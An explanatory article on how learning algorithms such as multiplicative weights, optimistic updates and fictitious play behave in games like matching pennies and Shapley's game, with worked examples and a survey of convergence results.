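# How learning AI agents behave in games without a pure equilibrium

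## Games in which every fixed choice can be beaten

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each participant gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own, such as a hand of poker or an auction for advertising space. Some games have a way to play that nobody has a reason to abandon once everyone has adopted it. In others, every fixed choice can be beaten. If a guard walks the same route each night, an intruder can wait for him to pass, and if a poker player bets only on strong cards, opponents soon learn to fold. The classical remedy is to choose at random, with the right probabilities.

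Computer programs now play many such games, and they often learn their probabilities from experience. A common method is self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for Go and poker, and researchers have since applied it to large language models (Cai, Luo and colleagues, *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, 2025). Game theorists and computer scientists have many results on whether programs that learn this way ever settle on the right probabilities, and some of those results are discouraging.

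### Matching pennies

The basic definitions go back to Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). A finite game consists of a set of players, a finite list of choices for each player, and a rule that gives each player a numerical payoff for every combination of choices. Matching pennies is one of the smallest interesting examples. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal it. If the coins match, Even wins Odd's coin; if they differ, Odd wins Even's. In the table, Even's payoff comes first.

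| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

One player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game.

A best response is the choice that earns a player the most against what the others are doing. A pure equilibrium is a set of fixed choices, one per player, in which everyone is playing a best response, so no player gains by changing alone. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium. Even wins when the two coins match and Odd wins when they differ, so the loser can always do better by switching. If both coins show heads, Odd does better by switching to tails. Even then does better by switching to tails, Odd by switching back to heads, and Even by switching back to heads. The players have now gone through all four combinations and returned to where they started.

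Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, call this a cycle of best responses. They sorted all two-player games with two choices per player by how the players rank the payoffs they have to compare. Leaving ties aside, there are 16 such orderings. Fourteen give at least one pure equilibrium, and the other two, which contain the cycle, give none. When the researchers drew payoff tables at random, cyclic games tended to have negatively correlated payoffs, meaning that the players' interests conflict.

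These games can still have an equilibrium if the players randomise. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a player chooses its actions. In matching pennies, a policy is a single number, the probability of showing heads. In larger games, a policy is more complex. In *EMAgnet* (2026), a paper on self-play training, it takes everything a player has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. A mixed equilibrium is a set of policies, at least one of them random, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

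To find the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies, suppose that Odd shows heads with probability *q*. Even's expected payoff is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. If *q* is above one half, Even should always show heads, and Odd would then want to show heads less often. If *q* is below one half, Even should always show tails, and Odd would then want to show tails less often. Even is willing to mix heads and tails only when *q* = 1/2, because the two choices then have the same expected payoff. By the same reasoning, Even must also show heads with probability one half, and each player's expected payoff is then zero.

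Nash derived the condition that an equilibrium policy gives positive probability only to choices that are best responses. All the choices in a mix must therefore have the same expected payoff, and the other player's probabilities make them equal. In a game like this one, a player's equilibrium probabilities therefore depend on its opponent's payoffs and not on its own. Suppose a sponsor adds two coins to Even's winnings whenever both players show heads, so that the +1 in the top left cell becomes +3 for Even and nothing changes for Odd. In the new equilibrium Even still shows heads half the time, even though heads now pays Even more, because Odd's payoffs are the same as before. Odd's probability of heads, *q*, falls to one third, the value at which Even's expected payoff from heads, 4*q* − 1, equals its expected payoff from tails, 1 − 2*q*.

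Nash also proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players may mix. His proof uses an adjustment that shifts each player's probability towards any choice that would do better than their present mix. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the adjustment leaves at least one combination of policies unchanged, and at that point no player can improve. Nash's example was a simplified three-player poker game with a single equilibrium, in which four of the betting probabilities lie strictly between zero and one. Nash's theorem does not guarantee that players who keep adjusting will ever reach an equilibrium.

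### How a program learns by repeated play

A learning program typically starts without a known equilibrium and often without the payoff table. It plays many rounds and moves probability towards the choices that have done well. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) study what is probably the most thoroughly analysed family of such programs, known as "follow the regularised leader". The program scores each choice by the total it would have earned so far. It then picks the policy that maximises its expected score minus a penalty for departing from an even mix. This penalty, called regularisation, stops the program from switching entirely to whichever choice is ahead. With the most common penalty, the probability of choice *a* is proportional to $e^{\eta S_a}$, where $S_a$ is its score and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. If heads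 leads tails by ten points and $\eta$ is 0.1, the program shows heads about 73% of the time.

The usual measure of how well such a program does is its regret, which is how much more it would have earned with the best option in hindsight. Write $u(a, b_t)$ for the payoff of choice *a* against the opponent's choice in round *t*, and $a_t$ for what the program in fact chose. Over *T* rounds,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, b_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t).$$

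A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round goes to zero whatever the opponent does. The best guarantee against an arbitrary opponent is total regret that grows like the square root of the number of rounds, *T*. Over 10,000 rounds, the shortfall is on the order of 100 payoff units, or a hundredth of a unit per round. Regret measures the shortfall only against a single choice held throughout, so a player can have low regret and still earn far less than somebody who changed choices at the right moments.

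Unlike regret, which is computed over a history of play, exploitability measures a policy as it stands. It is how much an opponent who knows the policy can gain over its own equilibrium payoff. If Even shows heads 70% of the time, the opponent can show tails every round and earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, compared with zero at equilibrium. For a pair of policies, *EMAgnet* and *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) average the players' possible gains, whereas *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) adds them up, so a figure of 0.2 in one paper may correspond to 0.4 in another. Under either convention, exploitability is zero exactly when the policies form an equilibrium.

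In large games nobody can compute the perfect opponent, so researchers train a strong one instead. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes this procedure for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers froze a copy of Solly and trained a second program solely to beat it. In the three-player version, the second program trained against two frozen copies. The trained opponents did worse as Solly played more games against itself. This method gives only a lower bound on how badly a program can be beaten, since a stronger opponent might find a weakness that this one missed.

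Exploitability can describe an agent's current policy or its average policy. The current policy is the one the agent uses now (papers call it the last iterate), and the average policy is the average of all the policies it has used so far. Suppose Even shows heads for 100 rounds and then tails for 100 rounds, while Odd, who has worked out the pattern, shows the opposite side each time. Both players' average policies are half heads and half tails, which is the equilibrium policy, yet Even has lost all 200 rounds. Even's regret is 200, because showing heads throughout would have won 100 rounds and lost 100, for a net score of zero.

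According to Cai and colleagues, in zero-sum games the exploitability of the average policies, added over the players, equals the sum of the players' regrets divided by the number of rounds. The average policies of two no-regret learners therefore approach an equilibrium. In the example, the sum is zero only because Odd's regret of −200 cancels Even's regret of 200. Odd's regret is negative because it did far better than any fixed choice could have. The relation doesn't limit how far the current policies can swing, and Cai and colleagues stress that many no-regret learners cycle or behave chaotically even in simple zero-sum games.

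How much this matters depends on which policy faces real opponents. Someone who computes a poker policy in advance can discard the current policy and use the average, but a program that learns while it bids in live auctions earns or loses money with its current policy. Fiegel and colleagues also describe a practical obstacle to averaging. It is easy when the policy is a table of probabilities, but it is unclear how to compute the average at all for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights.

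### Four separate questions

It is easy to confuse whether a game has a pure equilibrium, whether the learners reach any equilibrium (pure or mixed), whether they stay there, and whether an outsider can predict what they will do. Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open.

Whether a game has a pure equilibrium depends only on its payoffs. Matching pennies has none, no matter who plays it. Some automated markets cycle even though an equilibrium exists.

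Whether learners reach an equilibrium also depends on the learning rule. Flokas and colleagues cite a result of Hart and Mas-Colell that no learning rule leads to equilibrium in every game if each player adjusts without using the other players' payoffs. Learners can settle without reaching an equilibrium. Pangallo and colleagues found that learners who forget quickly, or who respond only weakly to payoffs, settle near an even mix of their choices, which may be far from any equilibrium.

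Here, an equilibrium is stable if learners who start close to it stay close and are drawn back. Flokas and colleagues proved that no mixed equilibrium is stable in this sense under "follow the regularised leader". For equilibria in which every choice has positive probability, the main argument is that a cloud of slightly different starting scores moves and changes shape as learning proceeds, but its volume stays constant, so it cannot shrink to a point. The proof assumes smooth, noiseless learning. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, added random errors to the payoffs that the learners observe. They found that each player's policy comes arbitrarily close to a fixed choice again and again, and that the process can converge only to a pure equilibrium, so it never converges in a game without one.

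A learner's mixed strategy can fail to converge even when its opponent already plays the equilibrium. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning* (Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai, 2020) considers a learner whose opponent tosses a fair coin every round. After *t* tosses, the share of heads typically differs from one half by about 1/√*t*. A learner with the best possible regret guarantee has to react to a gap of that size, because a real bias that small would already be worth exploiting. It therefore keeps responding to noise, and its own probabilities keep moving away from one half by amounts that don't shrink over time.

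These results cover broad families of learners, but not all of them. Fiegel and colleagues constructed programs whose current policies converge in zero-sum games, even when each player sees only its own payoffs. They also proved that the exploitability of the current policy can fall no faster than *T* to the power −1/4, compared with −1/2 for the average policy. Halving exploitability therefore takes about sixteen times as many rounds for the current policy, compared with four times as many for the average policy.

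An agent can be unpredictable in two ways. It may randomise with fixed probabilities that everyone knows, so that an outsider can describe its policy completely but can't predict its next move. If it plays heads with probability one half, an opponent can't profit from knowing this. Alternatively, its probabilities may keep changing. If it is currently playing heads nine times in ten, an opponent who can tell will profit, even if nobody can predict the agent's probabilities a thousand rounds ahead. These changes may be chaotic, meaning that they follow fixed rules but tiny differences at the start grow until long-run prediction fails. Pangallo and colleagues found chaos even in games with two choices per player. The motion was close to cyclical, though, and they concede that a player could plausibly guess the pattern and exploit it, at least until the effort of forecasting or the presence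 of rival forecasters complicates this.

Counting moves will not always distinguish an agent that randomises steadily from one that cycles, since each may play heads about five hundred times in a thousand rounds. The order of the moves is more informative. With steady randomisation, each move is independent of the one before, whereas Pangallo and colleagues expect that when learners cycle, heads will tend to follow heads for a while before they shift towards tails. They propose testing records of actual play for this pattern.

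## Matching pennies: why two learners circle the equilibrium

Matching pennies is simple enough that we can follow two learning programs by hand. Let *x* be the probability that Even shows heads and *y* the probability that Odd does. Both programs use multiplicative weights, the most common version of "follow the regularised leader". After each round, a program multiplies the weight of each choice by $e^{h \times \text{payoff}}$, where *h* is the step size, and rescales the weights so they add up to one. Suppose for now that each program receives the average payoff each of its choices would have earned against the opponent's current probabilities.

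The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds. The log-odds of heads, log(*x*/(1 − *x*)), are zero when *x* is one half and positive when heads is the likelier side. Heads earns Even 2*y* − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2*y*, so heads is ahead by 2(2*y* − 1). Odd wants the coins to differ, so its update has the opposite sign. In each round,

$$\log\frac{x}{1-x}\ \text{ rises by }\ 2h(2y-1), \qquad \log\frac{y}{1-y}\ \text{ falls by }\ 2h(2x-1).$$

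The players start at *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.5, with *h* = 0.5. Odd is equally likely to play heads or tails, so Even's two choices earn the same and *x* does not change. Even favours heads, so Odd's log-odds fall by 0.2, which takes *y* to about 0.45. Tails is now slightly better for Even, so *x* begins to fall as well.

| Updates | *x* (Even) | *y* (Odd) | *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
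| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.0600 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.0594 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.401 | 0.0587 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.365 | 0.0578 |
| 4 | 0.460 | 0.353 | 0.0567 |
| 7 | 0.297 | 0.510 | 0.0522 |
| 10 | 0.444 | 0.759 | 0.0452 |
| 14 | 0.845 | 0.530 | 0.0326 |

Even follows Odd towards tails, Odd turns back towards heads to avoid matching, and Even follows again. After fourteen updates, Odd is close to where it began, but Even has moved from 0.6 to 0.845. The programs have gone once around the equilibrium and ended up farther from it. The two players' total exploitability, which in this game is |2*x* − 1| + |2*y* − 1|, has risen from 0.20 to 0.75.

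### A circle in continuous time, a spiral in steps

The product *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*), in the last column of the table, explains the shape of the path. It measures how close the players are to the equilibrium, because it is largest there, at 1/16, and falls to zero as either player approaches a fixed choice.

Imagine first that the programs adjust continuously, in infinitely small steps. When Even's log-odds rise by a small amount, the logarithm of *x*(1 − *x*) changes by (1 − 2*x*) times that amount, and the same holds for Odd. The logarithm of the whole product then changes at the rate

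$$(1-2x)\cdot 2(2y-1)\;-\;(1-2y)\cdot 2(2x-1) \;=\; 0.$$

The two terms cancel exactly, so Odd's movement restores any closeness to the equilibrium that Even's movement removes. The product therefore stays constant, and the programs move around a closed loop forever.

Real programs take steps of finite size. On a plane with the two log-odds as axes, each loop is an oval around the equilibrium. Each simultaneous update moves in a straight line along the tangent to the oval at the current position, so it ends outside the oval. The product therefore shrinks with every update, unless the programs start exactly at the equilibrium. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't stop it. Close to the equilibrium, a loop takes roughly 2π/*h* updates. With *h* = 0.05, that is about 126 updates, and each loop is about 17% wider than the last. With *h* = 0.5, each loop is about four times as wide as the last.

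*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) describes the same geometry for larger zero-sum games whose only equilibrium gives every choice some probability. It defines an energy that is lowest at the equilibrium. Continuous learning keeps this energy constant, and ordinary multiplicative weights crudely approximates that motion in discrete steps.

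Bailey and Piliouras proved in 2018 that play under multiplicative weights spirals out towards the boundary, where at least one player has almost stopped using one of its choices. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, play does not stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium. In matching pennies, a program shows almost nothing but heads for long runs, followed by long runs of tails.

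### Why the averages still approach one half

Over the fourteen rounds in the example, Even's average probability of heads was 0.496 and Odd's was 0.546. Both averages are much closer to one half than the players' probabilities were in most individual rounds.

The update rule shows why. Even's log-odds rise by 2*h*(2*y* − 1) in each round, so their total change over *T* rounds records how far Odd has leaned towards heads overall. Rearranging gives

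$$\text{average of } y \;=\; \frac12 + \frac{\text{change in Even's log-odds}}{4hT}.$$

If Odd's average stayed away from one half, Even's log-odds would keep moving in one direction, in proportion to the number of rounds. On a spiral, they swing back and forth, so Odd's average approaches one half.

The general argument uses the relation given earlier between regret and the exploitability of the average policies. In a zero-sum game, the two players' actual earnings cancel when their regrets are added. The sum of the regrets is therefore the total that the players could earn if each made its best fixed choice against the other's average policy. This total equals the exploitability of the two averages multiplied by the number of rounds. In the example, the regrets add up to about 1.41 over 14 rounds, so the exploitability of the averages is 1.41/14, or about 0.10.

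For multiplicative weights with two choices and payoffs of plus or minus one, the textbook bound on regret after *T* rounds with step size *h* is log 2/*h* + *hT*/2. With a fixed step size, the second term grows in proportion to *T*, so the usual advice is to choose *h* in proportion to 1/√*T*. Over 10,000 rounds the best choice is about 0.012, which keeps each player's regret below 118 and the exploitability of the averages below 0.024. The bound holds against any opponent, so it can be loose when two learners face each other. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, studied online gradient descent, a close relative of multiplicative weights. They proved that in two-by-two zero-sum games its regret per round vanishes even with a fixed step size. Its policies keep moving away from the equilibrium, and the proof relies on this movement.

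### Fictitious play

The study of averages is older than multiplicative weights. In fictitious play, which Brown proposed around 1950, each player simply picks a best response to the average of what the opponent has done so far. The current policy is always a fixed choice, so it can never settle on a mix. Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games the averages nevertheless approach equilibrium. (In other games even the averages can keep moving, as in Shapley's game, the subject of the next section.)

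Robinson's proof guarantees only very slow progress. For a game with ten choices per player, its bound on exploitability falls like *t* to the power −1/18. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is *t* to the power −1/2. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), researchers have confirmed the conjecture for some special cases, including a generalisation of rock-paper-scissors. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) refutes the general conjecture with a ten-by-ten game in which exploitability falls no faster than *t* to the power −1/3. Earlier counterexamples relied on an adversarial rule for breaking ties between equally good choices, but in Wang's game ties occur only at the first step.

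*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then showed that the rate can be even slower than −1/3. For every whole number *k* from 2 upwards, it constructs a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 choices per player in which the rate is −1/*k*. Halving the exploitability takes 16 times as many rounds with 20 choices, and about a thousand times as many with 116. These games are specially built, so they are little guide to how fictitious play does on a typical game, but they do rule out a decent guarantee for all games.

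An average can also approach equilibrium without converging to a single policy. Consider a variant of matching pennies in which Odd pays Even one coin for a match and nothing otherwise, but may instead pay a fixed quarter of a coin. Odd does best to pay the quarter whenever Even shows heads with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so every policy in that range is an equilibrium policy for Even.

*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) uses this payoff table to introduce a general result. Suppose a player's equilibrium policies fill a region of this kind and all give every choice positive probability. If the player's average starts outside the region, as it does when the player begins without prior beliefs, then the average never converges to a single policy under fictitious play, no matter how the players break ties.

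Suppose heads is ahead in Even's accounts when its average enters the range. Odd responds with the flat payment, which adds the same amount to both of Even's choices, so heads stays ahead and Even keeps showing it until its average passes 3/4. Odd then switches to tails for a few rounds, which puts tails ahead, and Even's average moves back the other way. Each crossing takes about twice as many rounds as all the play before it. Even loses almost nothing, because every policy it passes through is an equilibrium policy. But the answer someone reads off depends on when they stop the program.

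### What the negative results assume

The negative results described in the first section rest on different assumptions, and matching pennies helps to tell them apart.

Flokas and colleagues assume continuous learning from expected payoffs and argue that it preserves volume, which in matching pennies means area on the log-odds plane. The speed of Even's log-odds depends only on Odd's position, and the speed of Odd's depends only on Even's, so a small patch of starting points can shear and bend but keeps its area. In continuous time, players who start near the equilibrium of matching pennies stay near it. Stability also requires that they be drawn back to it, and they are not. Apart from degenerate payoff tables, the result covers games with any number of players. Combined with earlier work, it shows that an equilibrium is stable under these dynamics exactly when every player has a single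 best response, and such equilibria are always pure.

Muthukumar and colleagues drop the assumption that players see expected payoffs, which they call the "telepathic" setting because it amounts to reading the opponent's probabilities. In their setting players see only which side of the coin came up. They study two-by-two games with a single equilibrium in which both players mix, and they make three assumptions about the learner:

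- Its regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does.
- It decides on the basis of the opponent's average behaviour so far and ignores the order of the moves.
- In any given round, its probability of a choice moves in one direction only as that average rises.

Two such learners cannot converge to the equilibrium. The result depends mostly on the first assumption. The third is mainly technical, and Muthukumar and colleagues conjecture that the result holds without it. A player who knew the payoffs could show heads half the time from the first round and never change. But against an opponent who always shows heads, this player would earn nothing on average, while always showing heads would have earned one coin per round, so its regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The regret guarantee rules this strategy out and forces the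 learner to keep responding to noise, as described earlier. Muthukumar and colleagues mention rules based on calibrated forecasts of the opponent that could converge but lack the no-regret guarantee.

### Optimistic updates

When players do see expected payoffs, a small change to the update rule turns the spiral inwards. The program counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before:

$$\log\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}} = \log\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} + 2h\big[\,2(2y_t-1)-(2y_{t-1}-1)\,\big],$$

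with the corresponding change for Odd. Twice the latest payoff minus the previous one equals the latest payoff plus its most recent change. The program is extrapolating: it responds to where the opponent seems to be heading. Researchers call this an optimistic update, and the idea goes back to work by Popov in 1980.

The following path starts from the same policies as before. The first round has no earlier payoff, so the program also uses the starting policies as the previous ones, which makes the first update the same as the ordinary one.

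| Updates | *x* (Even) | *y* (Odd) | *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.0600 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.0594 |
| 2 | 0.551 | 0.401 | 0.0594 |
| 3 | 0.478 | 0.400 | 0.0599 |
| 4 | 0.428 | 0.447 | 0.0605 |
| 7 | 0.501 | 0.551 | 0.0619 |
| 10 | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.0623 |
| 14 | 0.493 | 0.505 | 0.0625 |

By the third update, Even's probability has crossed one half and Odd's has stopped falling. With ordinary multiplicative weights, Even's was still at 0.527 at that point. Each player turns a little earlier, so their path moves inside the oval. After fourteen updates the exploitability is about 0.02, compared with 0.75 for ordinary multiplicative weights.

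Daskalakis and Panageas proved that optimistic multiplicative weights converges to the equilibrium in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. In the terms of Lazarsfeld and colleagues, the optimistic correction makes the learners lose energy. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024), Cai, Farina and colleagues report that the exploitability of the average strategies falls like 1/*T* with optimism and 1/√*T* without it.

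The fix depends on seeing expected payoffs. Muthukumar and colleagues extended their impossibility result to optimistic learners that see only the opponent's actual moves. Counting a move twice doesn't help these learners, because a single move is a very noisy sign of how the opponent's strategy is changing.

### How slow the current policy can be

Optimistic learners do well in matching pennies partly because its equilibrium is in the middle, with each player choosing heads half the time. Cai and colleagues found other two-by-two games in which these learners take arbitrarily long to get close to equilibrium. In the following example, each entry is what the first player pays the second.

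| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: A** | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| **First player: B** | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium the first player chooses A about 99% of the time and the second player about 49.5% of the time. Suppose both start by choosing A and B equally often. The second player soon prefers B, which makes B a worse choice for the first player, who moves almost entirely to A. The second player now earns 0.51 per round from A and 0.50 from B. Because this difference is so small, the second player's probability of choosing A rises slowly, over hundreds of rounds.

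During all those rounds, A remains the better choice for the first player, and its lead over B grows in the program's scores. Once the second player's probability of A passes 49.5%, the first player should start mixing in B, but it can't until B has made up that lead. Meanwhile, the second player's probability of A keeps climbing, well past the equilibrium. The two players then make another loop around the equilibrium, somewhat smaller than the last. In the simulations by Cai and colleagues, the first player's probability of B sometimes fell below $e^{-50}$, so they had to compute with a thousand digits of precision.

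Replacing the advantage of 0.01 with a smaller number δ makes the stall last longer. For any sufficiently small δ, some game of this form still has exploitability above a fixed constant after 1/δ rounds. Any guarantee for the current policy must therefore depend on something besides the number of choices and the number of rounds. The same holds for optimistic versions of "follow the regularised leader" with the other standard penalties.

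Cai and colleagues attribute this to the programs' long memory. A related method, optimistic gradient descent-ascent, adjusts the probabilities directly. Once the first player is at 100% A, further good rounds for A have no effect, so the player can move away from A quickly. The exploitability of the method's current policy falls at least as fast as 1/√*T* in every zero-sum game of a given size. Multiplicative weights has other advantages, including regret that grows much more slowly with the number of choices, so neither method is better for every purpose.

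Lazarsfeld and colleagues have since worked out how the delay depends on the game. When a player's probabilities are close to zero or one, the energy is almost flat in the direction the learners move, so each round removes very little of it. The number of rounds needed grows exponentially in 1/δ, where δ now stands for the smallest probability of any choice at equilibrium. They proved that this dependence cannot be improved for optimistic multiplicative weights. For other methods, the best attainable rate is not fully understood even in these simple zero-sum games, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026).

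A learner that converges slowly may still pass through good policies. In *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025), Cai, Farina and colleagues compared the current policies with the best pair so far and with a pair drawn at random from the run. For optimistic multiplicative weights in two-by-two games where both players mix at equilibrium, the exploitability of the best pair after *T* rounds falls at least as fast as *T* to the power −1/6. Lazarsfeld and colleagues improved the exponent to about −1/2. A randomly drawn pair can do far worse, because in some games its expected exploitability may fall no faster than 1/log *T*, so squaring the number of rounds only halves it.

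### Players who see only their own payoffs

A program bidding or trading in a live market often knows only what it chose and what it earned. Fiegel and colleagues proved that with only this information, the current policy's exploitability can fall no faster than about *t* to the power −1/4, the limit given in the first section. Their proof uses a game similar to matching pennies, with a small unknown number ε in the payoff table. One player's equilibrium policy plays its two actions equally often, whatever ε is. The other player's equilibrium policy depends on ε, so that player has to learn it.

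When the first player mixes half and half, both of the second player's choices have the same expected payoff whatever ε is, so the second player learns nothing about ε. If the first player is off by an amount *d*, each round gives the second player information proportional to (*d*ε)². With *d* constant, *T* rounds are enough to detect an ε of about *T* to the power −1/2. But if the first player is converging to the equilibrium, *d* must shrink too, which leaves the second player with less of the evidence it needs to converge. If *d* has to be about as small as ε, the total information is proportional to *T* × ε⁴, and the smallest detectable ε is about *T* to the power −1/4.

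The two methods in that paper came close to the limit, but one required the players to coordinate their exploration and the other had to know the length of the game in advance. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, removed both requirements. Each player adds a penalty equal to minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of its choices. The penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, so the player never quite stops trying any choice. The penalty's weight declines roughly like *t* to the power −1/4. With high probability, the exploitability of the current policy stays within a bound that falls at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, in every round. The paper is purely theoretical. The constants in its proof would be large, although Fiegel and colleagues conjecture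 that they would be reasonable in practice.

Learning is much easier when a player also sees the opponent's moves, because it can then estimate the payoff table cell by cell. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained a rate of −1/2 for the current policy, the same as for averages. Their program periodically solves the estimated game, with a logarithmic penalty that keeps the probability of every choice above zero, and uses the resulting policy until the next update. They point out that firms can see competitors' prices and that defenders can often see which target an attacker probed.

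Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, kept this rate and lowered the bound on the number of rounds needed when there are many choices. For a given accuracy, the new bound grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the earlier one grew with the fourth power of that number. With ten choices, the new bound is a thousand times smaller, ignoring constants.

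These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem of Muthukumar and colleagues. The program of Hait and colleagues estimates the game and plays close to its equilibrium, rather than simply reacting to the opponent's average. The guarantees also assume that both players run the same algorithm, so low regret isn't guaranteed against an opponent who does something else.

### Which policy to deploy

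In the fourteen rounds of ordinary multiplicative weights, the average policies had an exploitability of 0.10, while the latest policies had 0.75. A pair picked at random from the run would have 0.53 on average. The starting pair was the best in the run, at 0.20. In the optimistic run, the latest policies (0.02) were already better than the average policies (0.05).

If training finishes before the program meets real opponents, and the policy is small enough to store as a table, the average policy is usually the safest choice. Its guarantee requires only low regret and a zero-sum game, so it holds even when the current policies spiral.

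Averaging is harder with neural networks, as Fiegel and colleagues noted. One substitute is to store many snapshots and draw one at random at the start of every game. For an opponent who can't tell which one was drawn, this is equivalent to facing the average. If one snapshot is drawn and kept permanently, an opponent can study it, and the 1/log *T* result shows how poor such a snapshot may be. A developer who wants to keep a single snapshot should choose it by measuring exploitability, which in large games means training an opponent against each candidate. The other option is to train with a method whose current policy converges, typically by penalising movement away from a reference policy, as the later section on Stratego and poker describes.

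A program that learns while it is deployed has no such choice. One remedy, which Cai and colleagues proposed in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, is to have an inner learner keep adjusting while the program plays the running average of the inner learner's policies. Zhang uses a weighted version of the same idea. It works best when the program can record the opponent's moves, because the −1/4 limit applies to programs that see only their own payoffs.

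## Shapley's game: when even average play does not settle

In matching pennies, the two programs' policies spiral outwards while their averages approach the equilibrium. Shapley showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) that the averages can also circle forever when each player has three choices and the payoffs don't sum to zero. Until then, many theorists had believed that learning explained why players would end up at an equilibrium, according to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026).

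### One lap of the cycle

Two players, Chaser and Runner, each pick A, B or C. Chaser earns one coin if the letters match. Runner earns one coin if its letter comes right after Chaser's, with A following C. Otherwise neither earns anything. The table lists Chaser's payoff first.

| | Runner: A | Runner: B | Runner: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chaser: A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Chaser: B** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
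| **Chaser: C** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

*On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives the game in this form, which differs from Shapley's only in its labels. In every cell, at least one player would do better by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium. In the only mixed equilibrium, each player chooses each letter a third of the time and earns an average of 1/3 per round.

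Suppose both players use fictitious play, the rule from the previous section in which each player picks a best response to how often the opponent has played each letter. Chaser then picks the letter Runner has used most, and Runner picks the letter one ahead of the one Chaser has used most. Both start with A, and a player whose best choices are tied keeps its current letter.

| Run | Chaser | Runner | Rounds | Chaser's average policy afterwards (A, B, C) |
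|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | A | B | 2 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 3 | B | B | 4 | 43%, 57%, 0% |
| 4 | B | C | 7 | 21%, 79%, 0% |
| 5 | C | C | 12 | 12%, 42%, 46% |
| 6 | C | A | 19 | 7%, 24%, 69% |
| 7 | A | A | 29 | 43%, 15%, 42% |

Run 7 brings the players back to the first cell. The second lap's runs last 29, 44, 66, 98, 145 and 214 rounds.

Run 6 shows why the runs keep getting longer. Chaser stays with C until A becomes Runner's most common letter. Runner therefore has to choose A enough times to make up the 12 rounds of run 5, when Runner was still choosing C, and the 4 rounds of run 3, when B pulled ahead of A. Runner needs 3 more rounds on top of these because a letter has to overtake its rivals, not just draw level. For the same reasons, every later run lasts as long as the previous run plus the run three before it, plus 3 rounds.

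A sequence of this kind grows by a factor that approaches the solution of θ³ = θ² + 1, which is about 1.466, the same number Shapley obtained. Six runs make a lap, so each lap eventually takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before, and the latest lap makes up about 90% of all the rounds played so far. Past play never has enough weight to keep the average from swinging, and in the long run each letter's share of a player's average policy moves between about 13% and 59%.

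In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) simulated a closely related game. One player's average policy was (0.31, 0.60, 0.09) after 100,000 rounds and (0.39, 0.06, 0.55) after a million. He then tried 100,000 random starting policies, and about a third of them led to the equilibrium. This shows that not every path follows the cycle, which is consistent with Shapley's proof because the proof starts from a particular pair of choices.

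Biggar and Papadimitriou cite work by Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer on the replicator equation, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. In Shapley's game, the equation's averages approach the same closed path as fictitious play.

### Why six cells differ from four

Matching pennies also has a cycle of best responses, but its averages converge. The two games differ in how each player's lead for one choice over another changes from lap to lap. In matching pennies, under the continuous-time version of fictitious play, this lead returns to the same size after every lap. Each lap therefore takes the same time and makes up a smaller share of the history than the one before.

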